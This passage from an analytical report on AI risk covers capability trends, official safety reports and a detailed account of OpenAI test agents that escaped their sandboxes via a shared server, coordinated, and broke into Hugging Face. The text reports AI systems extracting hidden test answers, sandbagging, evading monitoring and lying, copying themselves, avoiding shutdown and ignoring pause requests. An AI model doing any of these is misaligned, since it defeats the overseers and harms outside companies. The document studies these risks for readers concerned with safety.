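The number *k* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *k* is 1 and the horizon is one hour, the agent has an 80% chance of completing a 15-minute task, a 50% chance at a one-hour task and a 20% chance at a four-hour task. Anyone who needs at least 80% reliability can therefore use it only for tasks of up to 15 minutes.

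A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents are typically several times faster at tasks they can do. The 50% success rate is an average, and results can differ widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human testers had never seen the projects before, so METR compares them to new employees or freelancers. Somebody who knew a project well would often be faster.

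*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) put the time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the best models, at about 50 minutes. A later version of the paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), put OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes. The time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024.

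If a horizon starts at *h*₀ and doubles every *d* months, then after *m* months it is *h*₀ × 2^(*m*/*d*). The table starts from one hour.

| Horizon to reach | Doublings needed | Months, doubling every 7 | Months, doubling every 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours (a working day) | 3 | 21 | 12 |
| 167 hours (a working month) | 7.4 | 52 | 30 |

Progress since then has followed the faster column. METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks they can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, this length grew about 48-fold, from 50 minutes, in the 20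 months after the first paper. The original doubling time of seven months would have taken it to only about six hours. The two measurements used different sets of tasks, so the comparison is rough, but the trend has not flattened so far.

These figures also allow a rough estimate of how quickly an inability argument goes out of date. Suppose a developer finds that its best model would need a horizon eight times longer to carry out a certain attack. With a seven-month doubling time that margin lasts 21 months, and with a 3.6-month doubling time it lasts less than 11. At the faster rate, a company that tests once a year could have a model reach that horizon between tests.

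### How good are the measurements?

Timing people on long tasks is expensive, so the scale is least reliable for those tasks, which matter most. When METR (2026) enlarged its task collection in January, it had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and estimated the rest. In the spring it reported that Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, but The Decoder pointed out that only five of the 228 tasks were that long. Most of the human times for the November update are also estimates.

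Cheating makes capability harder to measure. In June 2026, METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes broke the rules of a test, in one case by extracting hidden code that detailed the expected answer. Its time horizon was about 11 hours, with a range from five to 40, if METR counted these attempts as failures, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. The first figure is the better measure of honest work, but the ability to get around rules is also part of dangerous capability.

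In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested the assumption that each tenfold increase in length makes a task harder by the same amount. They found that difficulty for AI hardly changes for tasks between two and 30 minutes long, then climbs steadily. Progressing from three-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, so some of the early progress, but not the more recent progress, was less impressive than it looked.

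The growth rate is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data, treating the human completion times as uncertain, and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. At the current growth rate, that would shift the date of any milestone by about four months, which matters little to a question about the coming decades.

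A more serious objection is that the tasks are unlike most work. METR's update included some that need judgement. In one, models designed tests of AI for METR's own researchers to use, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff did not consider a single one useful. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, had a similar experience when it gave six models tasks from its own work. None met the standard it expects of an employee, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

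The writer and investor Ramez Naam (2026) estimated the difference in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data that OpenAI and Google had published about their own staff's use of AI. With the required success rate set at 80% instead of 50%, AI could handle real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolations from METR's chart gave figures 33 and 41 times higher, respectively. Some of the real tasks may have been impossible for anyone, which would make the models look worse than they are. Even so, a gap this large is a good reason not to read a horizon of a week as the ability to do any employee's job for a week.

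Models do worst where nobody can easily tell whether the work is good, such as choosing a research question. This weakness is less reassuring about danger, because an attacker trying to break into a computer knows at once whether the attack has worked, and can try again if it hasn't. METR's tasks are closer to hacking than to management.

### AI as a normal technology

The best general argument against inferring danger from such trends is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world greatly, but over decades and under human control. They treat the invention of methods, the development of products and their adoption as separate stages. A company can train a better model in months, but hospitals, banks and governments then take years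 to find uses for it, reorganise their work and satisfy regulators. They are slowest where mistakes are most serious. Factory owners needed roughly 40 years to get the full benefit of electric motors, because they first had to redesign their buildings and production lines.

Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings. An AI gets power when people give it access to money, machines or decisions, and they expect people to withhold that access until a system has proved reliable in less important work. They think more and more jobs will consist of supervising AI, using familiar methods such as audits, fail-safes and limits on what each system can reach. They also argue that a company that deploys an uncontrollable product would usually hurt itself first. They worry about accidents and misuse, but would rather make society resilient,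 for example with better defences against hacking, than rely on a model to refuse harmful requests, because a model asked to write a persuasive email often can't tell whether it is for marketing or fraud.

This position is more careful than "AI is too weak" because it would still hold if AI became much more capable, as long as adoption stayed slow and supervision stayed good. Both conditions are plausible in a hospital, but slow adoption gives people less protection from less cautious uses of AI. Attackers don't need a regulator's approval or a redesigned factory. AI companies adopt their own models almost immediately and give them broad access to company computers, as OpenAI had before its agents broke into Hugging Face.

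METR's own experiment gave Narayanan and Kapoor's view some support. In early 2025, Joel Becker and colleagues recruited 16 experienced programmers who maintained large open-source projects. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as bugs to fix, that took about two hours on average. For each task, the researchers decided at random whether the programmer could use AI. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used Cursor, a program for writing code with AI, and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

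The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. In fact, they took 19% longer when they were allowed to use it. They knew their projects very well and had high standards, and they accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, so they spent much of their time checking and correcting code that they did not keep. Skilled people had used a tool for weeks and still could not tell whether it was helping them, which is a concern for any plan that relies on people noticing when AI has gone wrong.

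The slowdown result was out of date in less than a year. In February 2026 METR published a follow-up with newer tools, in which programmers from the original group were about 18% faster with AI, though the range of uncertainty still included no effect. METR also considered these data unreliable, because some programmers refused to work without AI and others held back the tasks for which they most wanted it. This probably made AI look less useful than it was.

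### Missing preconditions and stronger successors

In late November 2025, El Louadi of the University of Tunis argued in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that an AI catastrophe of the kind Good and Bostrom described requires sustained self-improvement, autonomous strategic awareness and lethal misalignment that nobody can fix. Sixty years after Good's article, researchers had observed none of the three. People, rather than AI systems, had devised every major advance in model design since 2023, and improvement had cost more and more money instead of speeding up by itself. El Louadi concluded that talk of extinction distracts from unemployment, surveillance and the concentration of power in a few companies.

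Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. El Louadi's chart of smooth progress is calculated from the growth in computing power and the scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues, not from measured results. Because that law is smooth, the chart could not have shown a sudden acceleration. El Louadi also cites smaller yearly gains on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, as a sign of diminishing returns. The gain fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, but by then the best models were close to full marks, so large gains were no longer possible. METR's time horizon, which has no maximum score, was growing faster than before.

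The claim about self-improvement is also out of date. Anthropic's July 2026 policy set a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a model crosses it when overall progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has.

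METR staff with unusually deep access to Anthropic reached a similar estimate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports their finding that capabilities were advancing at about twice the earlier rate, with a range from 1.3 to three times, and that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot check this properly because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). People also still direct the research, so it is not yet the runaway process that Good imagined. But El Louadi had counted "exactly zero instances" of that process, and within a year it existed to some degree.

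Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would not have been reassured even if El Louadi had been right on every point. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, they argue that the weakness of present AI is little evidence of how its successors will behave. Developers may train a system that behaves well in every situation they have tested but has quite different goals. They can find and correct such faults while the system is weak, but they cannot test in advance how it will behave once it is strong enough to defeat any attempt to correct it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to a space probe, which engineers can examine on the ground but cannot reach after launch.

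This is a good reply to anyone who concludes that AI is safe because today's systems are weak. Pointing out that no AI has ever taken over is like pointing out that a probe still in the workshop has never failed in space. The reply is less convincing as an argument for the claim in the book's title, that everyone will die. If the behaviour of weak systems is a poor guide to that of strong ones, then the cheating and sandbagging of today's models is also only limited evidence that their successors will be lethal. Progress may also be gradual enough for developers to learn something useful from each model before they build the next. But with horizons doubling every 3.6 months, developers who have six months to learn from one model will then face a successor that can handle tasks about three times as long.

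## Official findings on loss of control and misuse, February to July 2026

Companies had run most of the tests of 2023 to 2025 on their own models and judged the results themselves. For a more independent view, governments at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England commissioned a regular review of the science. The second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, came out on 3 February 2026 and is probably the most careful official statement that AI cannot yet escape human control. In it, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) concluded that current systems "lack the capabilities" to do so.

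### How the February report was made

About 30 people wrote the report under Yoshua Bengio, and more than 100 experts contributed. The UN, the EU, the OECD and 29 countries each nominated a member of an advisory panel, which gave only technical feedback. Companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI also commented on the draft, as did charities and research institutes. The writers had full discretion over the text.

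The contributors disagreed about AI. The senior advisers included Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who were worried about extinction, but also Thomas Dietterich, who in 2015 had called loss of control a remote risk, and Arvind Narayanan, who thinks of AI as a normal technology. Narayanan's co-author Sayash Kapoor was one of the writers. Such a mixed group was unlikely to let through wild claims in either direction, although nobody had to endorse every sentence. A long review dates quickly, and the writers used only evidence published before December 2025.

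### Seven abilities and one missing combination

Bengio and colleagues considered only severe cases of active loss of control. They listed seven abilities that could help a system escape control, including the ability to infer what people believe and want. The table gives their evidence on the other six.

| Ability | Early sign | What was still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out long plans alone | The length of task that agents could handle was doubling about every seven months. | Agents reliably failed at longer tasks, lost track of their progress and often could not adapt to surprises. |
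| Deceiving people | A game-playing AI excused its silence by claiming to be on the phone with its girlfriend. | The known examples were fairly simple. |
| Recognising its own situation | OpenAI's o3 wondered in its written reasoning whether a task was a test of its alignment. | Not much: leading models were starting to do this reliably in experiments. |
| Evading oversight | Researchers told models to reach a goal "at all costs", and some disabled simulated monitoring and then lied about it. | This happened in laboratories, and the models usually failed in basic ways or got caught. |
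| Persuading people | In experiments, AI-written text could change people's beliefs as effectively as text by human writers. | Real manipulation with AI had occurred but was not widespread. |
| Copying itself and surviving | One model copied what researchers had described as its own files to a new server. | Models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computers. |

The main reason for "not yet" was that a system would have to combine several of these abilities, in the right order, over a long time and in the real world, and no system came close to this. It is a good reason, but it could stop being true quite suddenly, because a modest improvement in reliability at each step can greatly raise the chance of completing them all. Suppose an escape takes ten steps and failure at any one of them ends it. A system that succeeds at each step 80% of the time will complete all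 ten about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). At 95% per step, it will complete all ten about 60% of the time.

Loss of control would also require the system to use its abilities against people's wishes. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. Its designers wanted it to fetch the coin, but it had learned to go to a place, and nothing in its training could have revealed the difference. A person could also deliberately set an AI system against human control, out of malice or because they had become attached to it and wanted to free it.

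Bengio and colleagues called the likelihood, nature and timing of the risk "unusually ambiguous". Some experts they cite consider human extinction plausible, while others think that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Nobody had worked out in detail how a loss of control would unfold, or how capable a model would have to be before governments should require precautions. The laboratory examples were also hard to interpret. A model that lies after researchers tell it to succeed at all costs may be showing a dangerous tendency or just following a badly written instruction. Good behaviour was becoming harder to interpret too, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently outside it, and some models learned to hide their cheating when researchers penalised them for it.

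The February report therefore supports the claim that AI in late 2025 could not cause an existential catastrophe by escaping control, but gives little support to the claim that this will remain true for decades. Bengio and colleagues considered it plausible that progress would stall before 2030, continue at the same rate or speed up dramatically.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 24 February, three weeks after the report came out, Anthropic's staff began using an early version of a model called Claude Mythos Preview. The company was worried that the model might damage internal systems, so it first spent 24 hours checking the model's behaviour, which it had never done before.

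In April Anthropic announced that it would not release Mythos Preview to the public, although its safety policy did not require it to withhold the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model gives its hacking ability as the main reason. Mythos Preview could find and exploit flaws in major operating systems and web browsers by itself, including flaws the software's makers did not know about. Anthropic gave access only to organisations that maintain important software, so that they could fix the flaws before attackers had a similar tool.

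The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes some of the flaws the model found. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system famous for its security, and let an attacker crash a machine by sending it two messages. Another was in a widely used video program, in a piece of code that automated tools had tested five million times. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 with help from advanced models, up from 20 to 30 a month in 2025.

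*Claude Mythos*, by the blogger thezvi, identifies GPT-2 as the only precedent. OpenAI held GPT-2 back at first because it did not know what people would do with it, and the model turned out to be harmless. Anthropic had much better evidence than OpenAI had in 2019, since the flaws were real and other organisations could check them, so there is less reason to suspect hype.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests whether models can break into simulated computer networks. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to carry out a whole attack on the institute's small test network, where earlier models had managed only parts of one. The network was weakly defended, so the result does not show that the model could have broken into a well-defended network, such as a bank's. The main reason for the February verdict was that models lacked the necessary combination of abilities,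 but Mythos Preview had that combination, at least for hacking.

Long tasks had also become less of an obstacle, since METR's estimate of the model's time horizon, though uncertain, was several times GPT-5's. Other parts of the February verdict had changed less. Breaking into a network on a tester's instructions does not show that the model would decide to do so itself, and neither the break-in nor the time-horizon estimate shows that it could have survived a determined attempt to shut it down.

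Mythos Preview also showed how better behaviour can create new risks. According to the system card passage quoted in the forum post *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, the model was so reliable that Anthropic's staff used it more widely, often with more access and less supervision than earlier models had. It rarely went wrong, but when it did, it sometimes took reckless measures to finish a difficult task, and early versions seem to have hidden this a few times. In the earlier formula for yearly risk, *N* × *p*, a more reliable model lowers *N*, the number of serious errors. But if people respond by giving it more access, they raise *p*, the chance that any one error becomes a catastrophe.

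### What Anthropic meant by "low" risk

In February 2026 Anthropic changed how it judged its models. Under its old policy it had to decide whether each model needed the safeguards of a particular AI Safety Level. It still has to say whether a model has crossed a threshold, but it now also publishes regular risk reports in which it judges the overall danger. When a new model is much more capable than those in the last risk report, the company must explain what has changed. It did so for Mythos Preview in the system card and concluded that "catastrophic risks remain low".

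| Danger | Anthropic's judgement | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| People with basic scientific training make a known chemical or biological weapon | "very low but not negligible" | Filters block dangerous requests, and security measures make the model hard to steal. |
| Expert teams make a new weapon far deadlier than COVID-19 | "low (with substantial uncertainty)" | The model is weak at open-ended scientific reasoning and at judging which ideas are worth pursuing. |
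| A misaligned model takes actions that make a later catastrophe much more likely | "very low, but higher than for previous models" | It is Anthropic's best-behaved model by nearly every measure, but it is also more capable, so its rare failures can be more serious. |
| AI speeds up research so much that it upsets international security | Below the threshold, but Anthropic is less sure of this than for any earlier model | Progress had been faster than expected, but Anthropic attributed this to causes other than AI doing the research. |

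Only the second and fourth judgements rest on the model's lack of capability. For known weapons, Anthropic found it hard to be confident whether the model had crossed the threshold, so it relied on its safeguards. For misalignment, it relied largely on the model's behaviour. So by April 2026, a leading developer was no longer saying that its best model was safe simply because it was too weak.

This makes the competence of Anthropic's staff more important. The company admitted that late in testing it found oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model's abilities and to trust the monitoring of the model's written reasoning too much. Mythos Preview also scored so well on many objective tests that they no longer revealed its limits, so Anthropic had to rely more on opinion. For example, it asked 18 staff members about the model's strengths and weaknesses. One of them thought it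 could already replace a junior researcher, according to *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card*.

"Low" is hard to interpret because Anthropic gave no number. A yearly risk of one in 1,000 and a yearly risk of one in a million might both seem low, but the first would be about as large as some estimates of the risk of accidental nuclear war. The meaning of "catastrophic" also varies. Anthropic's policy uses it for the most severe harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". For legal purposes, the company uses a much broader definition, including any single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes a billion dollars in damage.

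In the same document, Anthropic warned that keeping the risk low could become a major challenge if progress continued, which is in some tension with its main conclusion. It called it "alarming" that the world seemed to be heading quickly towards superhuman systems without stronger safety measures across the industry. A company that sells AI has less to gain from saying that the industry is unprepared than from calling its own model safe, although it could benefit if strict rules hurt its smaller competitors.

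In June Anthropic released two stronger models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered it to block all foreign nationals from using them, including its own foreign employees, and Anthropic switched the models off worldwide. Abdulla (2026), in *UN panel warns no guarantee AI stays under human control*, explains that somebody had reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards that would let people use it to find software flaws. Anthropic disputed this but added new safeguards, and the department lifted the order on 30 June. The episode shows that a government can still get a company to turn off its most advanced models within days. This is good evidence that humans will intervene in time, although the models did not resist and Anthropic cooperated.

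### Can AI help a novice make a biological weapon?

Biological attacks are the form of misuse most relevant to extinction, because a disease can spread far beyond where somebody releases it. Models have had extensive biological knowledge for some time. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of experts at diagnosing problems in laboratory work with viruses. But the study used written questions, and an attacker would have to do the laboratory work by hand.

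Researchers measure the practical danger with uplift trials. They give one group access to an AI model and another only the internet, then compare how well the groups do at a safer substitute for the real task. The early trials found little or no effect, but they were small and the models soon went out of date. Anthropic's 2025 trial of written plans with Claude Opus 4 was the first published trial to find a large effect.

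Hands-on results have been much less dramatic. In the most informative trial so far, run in the summer of 2025 and published in February 2026, Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models or only the internet for laboratory tasks related to work with viruses. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, a difference of about one person. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks, but these differences could easily have been due to chance.

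This trial is the best evidence that AI did not turn novices into competent laboratory workers in 2025. However, so few people in either group finished that it could have missed a moderate effect, and the participants used models from before Mythos Preview. People also get better at using AI with practice, so a determined attacker with a year to practise might do better than a volunteer.

Anthropic asked people with doctorates in biology to plan a catastrophic attack with help from Mythos Preview, then assessed whether the plans would work. Every plan had at least one critical flaw, including those the model produced by itself, whereas specialists could consistently produce largely feasible plans. The specialists who examined the model found it very good at bringing together published knowledge but poor at anything new. It made plans too complicated and could not reliably tell which ones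 were practical. Anthropic concluded that the model multiplies the abilities people already have, which suggests that it would be more useful to a trained biologist than to someone without training.

These trials took place without the model's usual safeguards, so they measured what it could do for someone who had bypassed those safeguards. Anthropic also compared its model with the tools available in 2023. This comparison is a sensible way to measure how much AI has changed the danger overall, but it is less useful for measuring what Mythos Preview adds beyond the models that anyone can already use.

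An attacker still faces several obstacles. Equipment is expensive, suppliers control many of the materials, and the work has many steps that often fail even for trained people. Some experts quoted in the February report think these obstacles still stop most novices.

The February report also contains a clear example of human neglect. In a survey of 375 specialised AI tools for biology, only 3% had any safeguards. Of the best-performing tools, 23% had high potential for misuse, and most of those were fully open for anyone to download and change. The tools' developers could have taken precautions and mostly did not. But this neglect would hardly matter if the tools were useless, so it does not show that human error is a bigger problem than capability.

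### The UN panel's "no scientific guarantees"

On 1 July 2026 the UN's scientific panel published its Preliminary Report. It is broader than the February report, with sections on jobs, schools, farming and children's rights, but it leaves out military uses of AI, which the panel's mandate excludes. The 40 members affirmed "their broad, but not unilateral, agreement", so not every member supports every sentence. The first comprehensive report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026).

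The panel wrote, "There are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions". It reported growing evidence that agents were already doing so, and said that reliable ways to keep control over highly autonomous systems were lacking. In laboratories, some systems had broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

Journalists tended to make the panel's sentence sound stronger. Abdulla's headline was about AI staying under human control, and Le Poidevin reported that there were no guarantees against catastrophic harm. The panel did warn elsewhere of possible catastrophic outcomes, but this sentence is only about instructions. An agent violates an instruction if it deletes a file its user told it not to delete, and the user can usually restore the file.

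The lack of a scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions is more serious than it would be for most machines, though it does not show how likely a disaster is. Employees and aircraft engines come with no such guarantee either, but engineers know roughly how often engines fail because they have watched millions of flights, and engines do not behave differently when tested. Nobody has comparable figures for AI agents, which are new and change every few months. The United Nations panel also notes that some agents can recognise a test and do worse on purpose.

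The February and July reports do not contradict each other. In February, Bengio and colleagues concluded that current systems lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control. In July, the panel wrote mainly about safeguards and concluded that current ones could not adequately manage the risk of losing control of agents. It did not say whether systems still lacked those abilities. Both conclusions could be true if current systems are too weak to escape control and current safeguards would fail to contain stronger ones.

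Little of the change in tone came from new experiments on loss of control. The panel cited a 2024 review of AI deception for its claim that models lie and cheat to avoid being shut down, and it relied on the February report in several places. Bengio led the February report and co-chaired the panel, and two of the report's senior advisers, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, also sat on the panel. The agreement between the two groups is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they were separate.

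The speed and use of AI had changed more. The panel reported that task lengths might be doubling faster than the February report had said, citing Mythos Preview as an example, and that AI was writing 75% of developers' new code. Maria Ressa, the journalist who co-chairs the panel, said the risks to societies, security and the human species were already "too high" (UN News, 2026). The evidence on disobedience still came mostly from laboratories, but within weeks agents got into the systems of companies that had not agreed to take part in any test. The panel returned to the subject in a brief that September.

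## The agent incidents of summer 2026: human error or machine capability

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet without permission and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The incident is the best real-world test so far of the claim that human error is the greater danger. OpenAI's staff had missed several warnings, which supports the claim, but the agents also did things that no AI could have done three years earlier.

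The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to obtain a hidden piece of data, called a flag. The agents ran in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) with no direct access to the internet, but they could install software from a shared server inside OpenAI. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had never meant to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

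### From a missing file to a break-in

OpenAI's technical report traces the trouble to a training exercise on 8 May, when an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using online files that it could not open. Nobody had meant to make the task impossible. The agent tried and failed to reach the internet through the software server, but it left a file on the server. Four days later, an agent that lacked a different file wrote a note on the server asking other agents to upload it. Others soon found such notes and added their own. They could do this without hacking anything because OpenAI had given them all the same login.

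By 26 May, agents had found a flaw in the server that let them reach the internet. Around that time, an OpenAI team saw an agent going online and using a message board on the server, but the leaders who dealt with the later emergency did not know that the board existed or why it mattered. On 26 June, agents gained administrator access to the server. A security tool raised an alarm the next day, and staff traced the activity to ExploitGym agents that were using the server as a message board. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 4 July, the agents sent so much traffic that the server failed. Staff found that agents had taken it over, so they replaced it, which also erased the message board. They resumed testing on 7 July.

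Agents were online again the next day. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what they did from more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, which include the agents' written reasoning. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible used the new server to ask for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. About 1,200 agents eventually took part.

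The agents soon worked out how to produce the flag for any task, which would have been enough for a perfect score. But some had read the published paper on ExploitGym and inferred that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version made no such check, yet hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways to fool one. This search led them to Hugging Face, where they might find out how the scoring worked.

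On 10 July one agent found 14 working login credentials for Hugging Face in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. Early on 11 July the same agent got Hugging Face's servers to reveal confidential data, and that afternoon another agent ran its own commands on them. About 700 agents joined the attack. In under 13 hours they went from running commands on one small part of the system to controlling machines in several groups of servers. Many agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. METR does not know why, but suspects that something outside the agents shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

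When Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, it did not know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. By then agents were attacking OpenAI's own systems. On 19 July they gained administrator access to a research cluster, and a security alarm the same day finally led staff to investigate the tests. On 20 July staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and realised that the two companies were probably investigating the same incident.

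In its first account, published on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role and described the models as looking for the test answers. METR later found that most agents focused more on how the scoring worked, and that far more agents were involved than outsiders had assumed. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) contrasts METR's figure, published on 26 August, with earlier reports of one or two agents. OpenAI published its full account the same day and confirmed METR's figure.

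### Human failures and unprompted actions

The table sets the main human failures beside what the agents did without instructions from anybody.

| Part of the incident | What people did or failed to do | What the agents did unprompted |
|---|---|---|
| The tasks | OpenAI set tasks that may have had no solution and let some agents work on them for days. | They rarely gave up, and many looked for ways to cheat. |
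| Isolation | OpenAI connected the sandboxes to a server that was itself online. Until July, many agents shared one login for it. | They turned the server into a message board and found unknown flaws in it that got them online. |
| Monitoring | OpenAI did not run its monitors of written reasoning on these tests. | They divided up the work and attacked another company. |
| Warning signs | Staff saw signs of the message board in late May and again on 27 June, but agents kept running. | They took over the server and shared what they learned. |
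| The restart | Staff resumed testing two days after finding that agents had taken over the server. | They had a new message board by the next day. |
| Hugging Face | Somebody had left users' credentials in public, and the company's software had flaws. | They combined the credentials with flaws that nobody had known about. |

OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that make its models refuse to help with hacking, because it wanted to measure the most that the models could do. This might look like an error, but it was a reasonable choice. However, OpenAI could have measured the models' ability while also monitoring their written reasoning, as it already did for most coding agents its staff used.

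The impossible tasks did a great deal of harm. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. ExploitGym's developers had warned that some tasks might be impossible, so removing the unsolved ones, or telling agents that they could report a task as broken, would have been a simple precaution.

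### What better precautions would have done

Competent precautions would probably have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents got into Hugging Face's systems. It also found that models were over 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure during the test when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software that customers get. The simplest precaution, which needed no new technology, would have been to stop the test on 27 June and keep it stopped until staff understood the message board.

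These estimates are probably too favourable. OpenAI's engineers had improved their monitor with the incident in mind, so it was better at recognising this behaviour than a monitor would have been in early July. If a hundredfold reduction applied evenly to the 700 agents, seven attackers would remain, and a single agent had found the credentials. But those seven would have had far fewer others to learn from, so the attack would probably not have gone as far. Alerts also work only if people act on them, and the staff who received the June alert correctly identified its source, then decided to let the test continue.

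In Reason's terms, that decision was probably a knowledge-based mistake. Security teams have procedures for intruders, but few had any for a program under test that had started sending messages to copies of itself. OpenAI has since written rules about who must respond to such behaviour and who can stop a run. Responders are now supposed to pause the activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false.

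Almost everything known about the human failures comes from OpenAI, whereas an airline would not normally be the main source on its own maintenance after a crash. METR studied the agents' behaviour, but its agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's safeguards, its investigation and its plans for preventing another incident. The investigation also left out the training in May and the attack on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* stresses that METR was engaged to review specific questions briefly, not to find the root cause.

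Even METR's study of the agents' behaviour was limited. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They could not run the research model themselves, and OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report. They had far too much text to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. METR noticed no lies in this analysis but could not rule them out. It found that the model tended to adopt the agents' point of view and sometimes described malicious acts too charitably. METR's counts of agents and messages are more reliable than its account of the agents' motives, because its data covered well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

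### The same mistakes with the models of 2023

The same mistakes with GPT-4 would almost certainly not have harmed Hugging Face. GPT-4 failed ARC's test of whether it could survive on its own. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of 50 minutes, and projecting back from that at METR's seven-month doubling time gives about five minutes for GPT-4. Some of the agents in July worked for days. They also found flaws the software's makers had missed and built on one another's discoveries.

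OpenAI could have run thousands of copies of GPT-4 with a shared login, impossible tasks and no monitoring. The copies might have left files on the server, and a few might have noticed one another's files, but they very probably would not have taken over the server and then broken into a well-run technology company. No model completed an attack on even the UK AI Security Institute's small test network until April 2026.

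The precautions OpenAI neglected had not been necessary three years earlier. This fits the *N* × *p* model, in which capability raises the chance that any one error becomes a disaster. More capable models account for nearly all of the difference between the harm these mistakes did in 2026 and the harm they would have done in 2023. But OpenAI could have prevented most of the damage more easily by being careful than by making its models less capable. People who agree on the facts can therefore reach different answers depending on whether they ask what caused the incident or how to prevent the next one.

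The number of agents mattered as well as their skill. METR found that the agents together achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even if it ran for a long time. One agent took over the research of another that was running out of time, then assigned work to hundreds of others. Agents near the end of their computing budgets ran experiments that might make them fail their own tasks, so that the others could learn from the results. But some agents interfered with one another's work or ignored requests to pause, and one crashed permanently while testing a way to restart its machine.

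### What the agents had learned in training

Neither human error nor capability fully explains why the agents attacked. A capable agent that kept to its task would have been harmless in the same sandbox. OpenAI had instructed each agent to use only one specified flaw in one specified program, so the agents that attacked Hugging Face were misaligned in the sense that they pursued goals their developers had not intended.

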